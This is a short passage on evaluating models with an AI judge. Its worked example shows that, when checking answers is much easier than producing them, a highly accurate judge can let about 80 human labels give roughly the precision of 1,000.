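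The limit also doesn't apply when checking solutions is much easier than producing them. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a judge labels 98% of the model's solutions correctly and errs only by rejecting correct ones. Then ρ² is about 0.92, and 80 human labels with the judge could give about the same precision as 1,000 without it.
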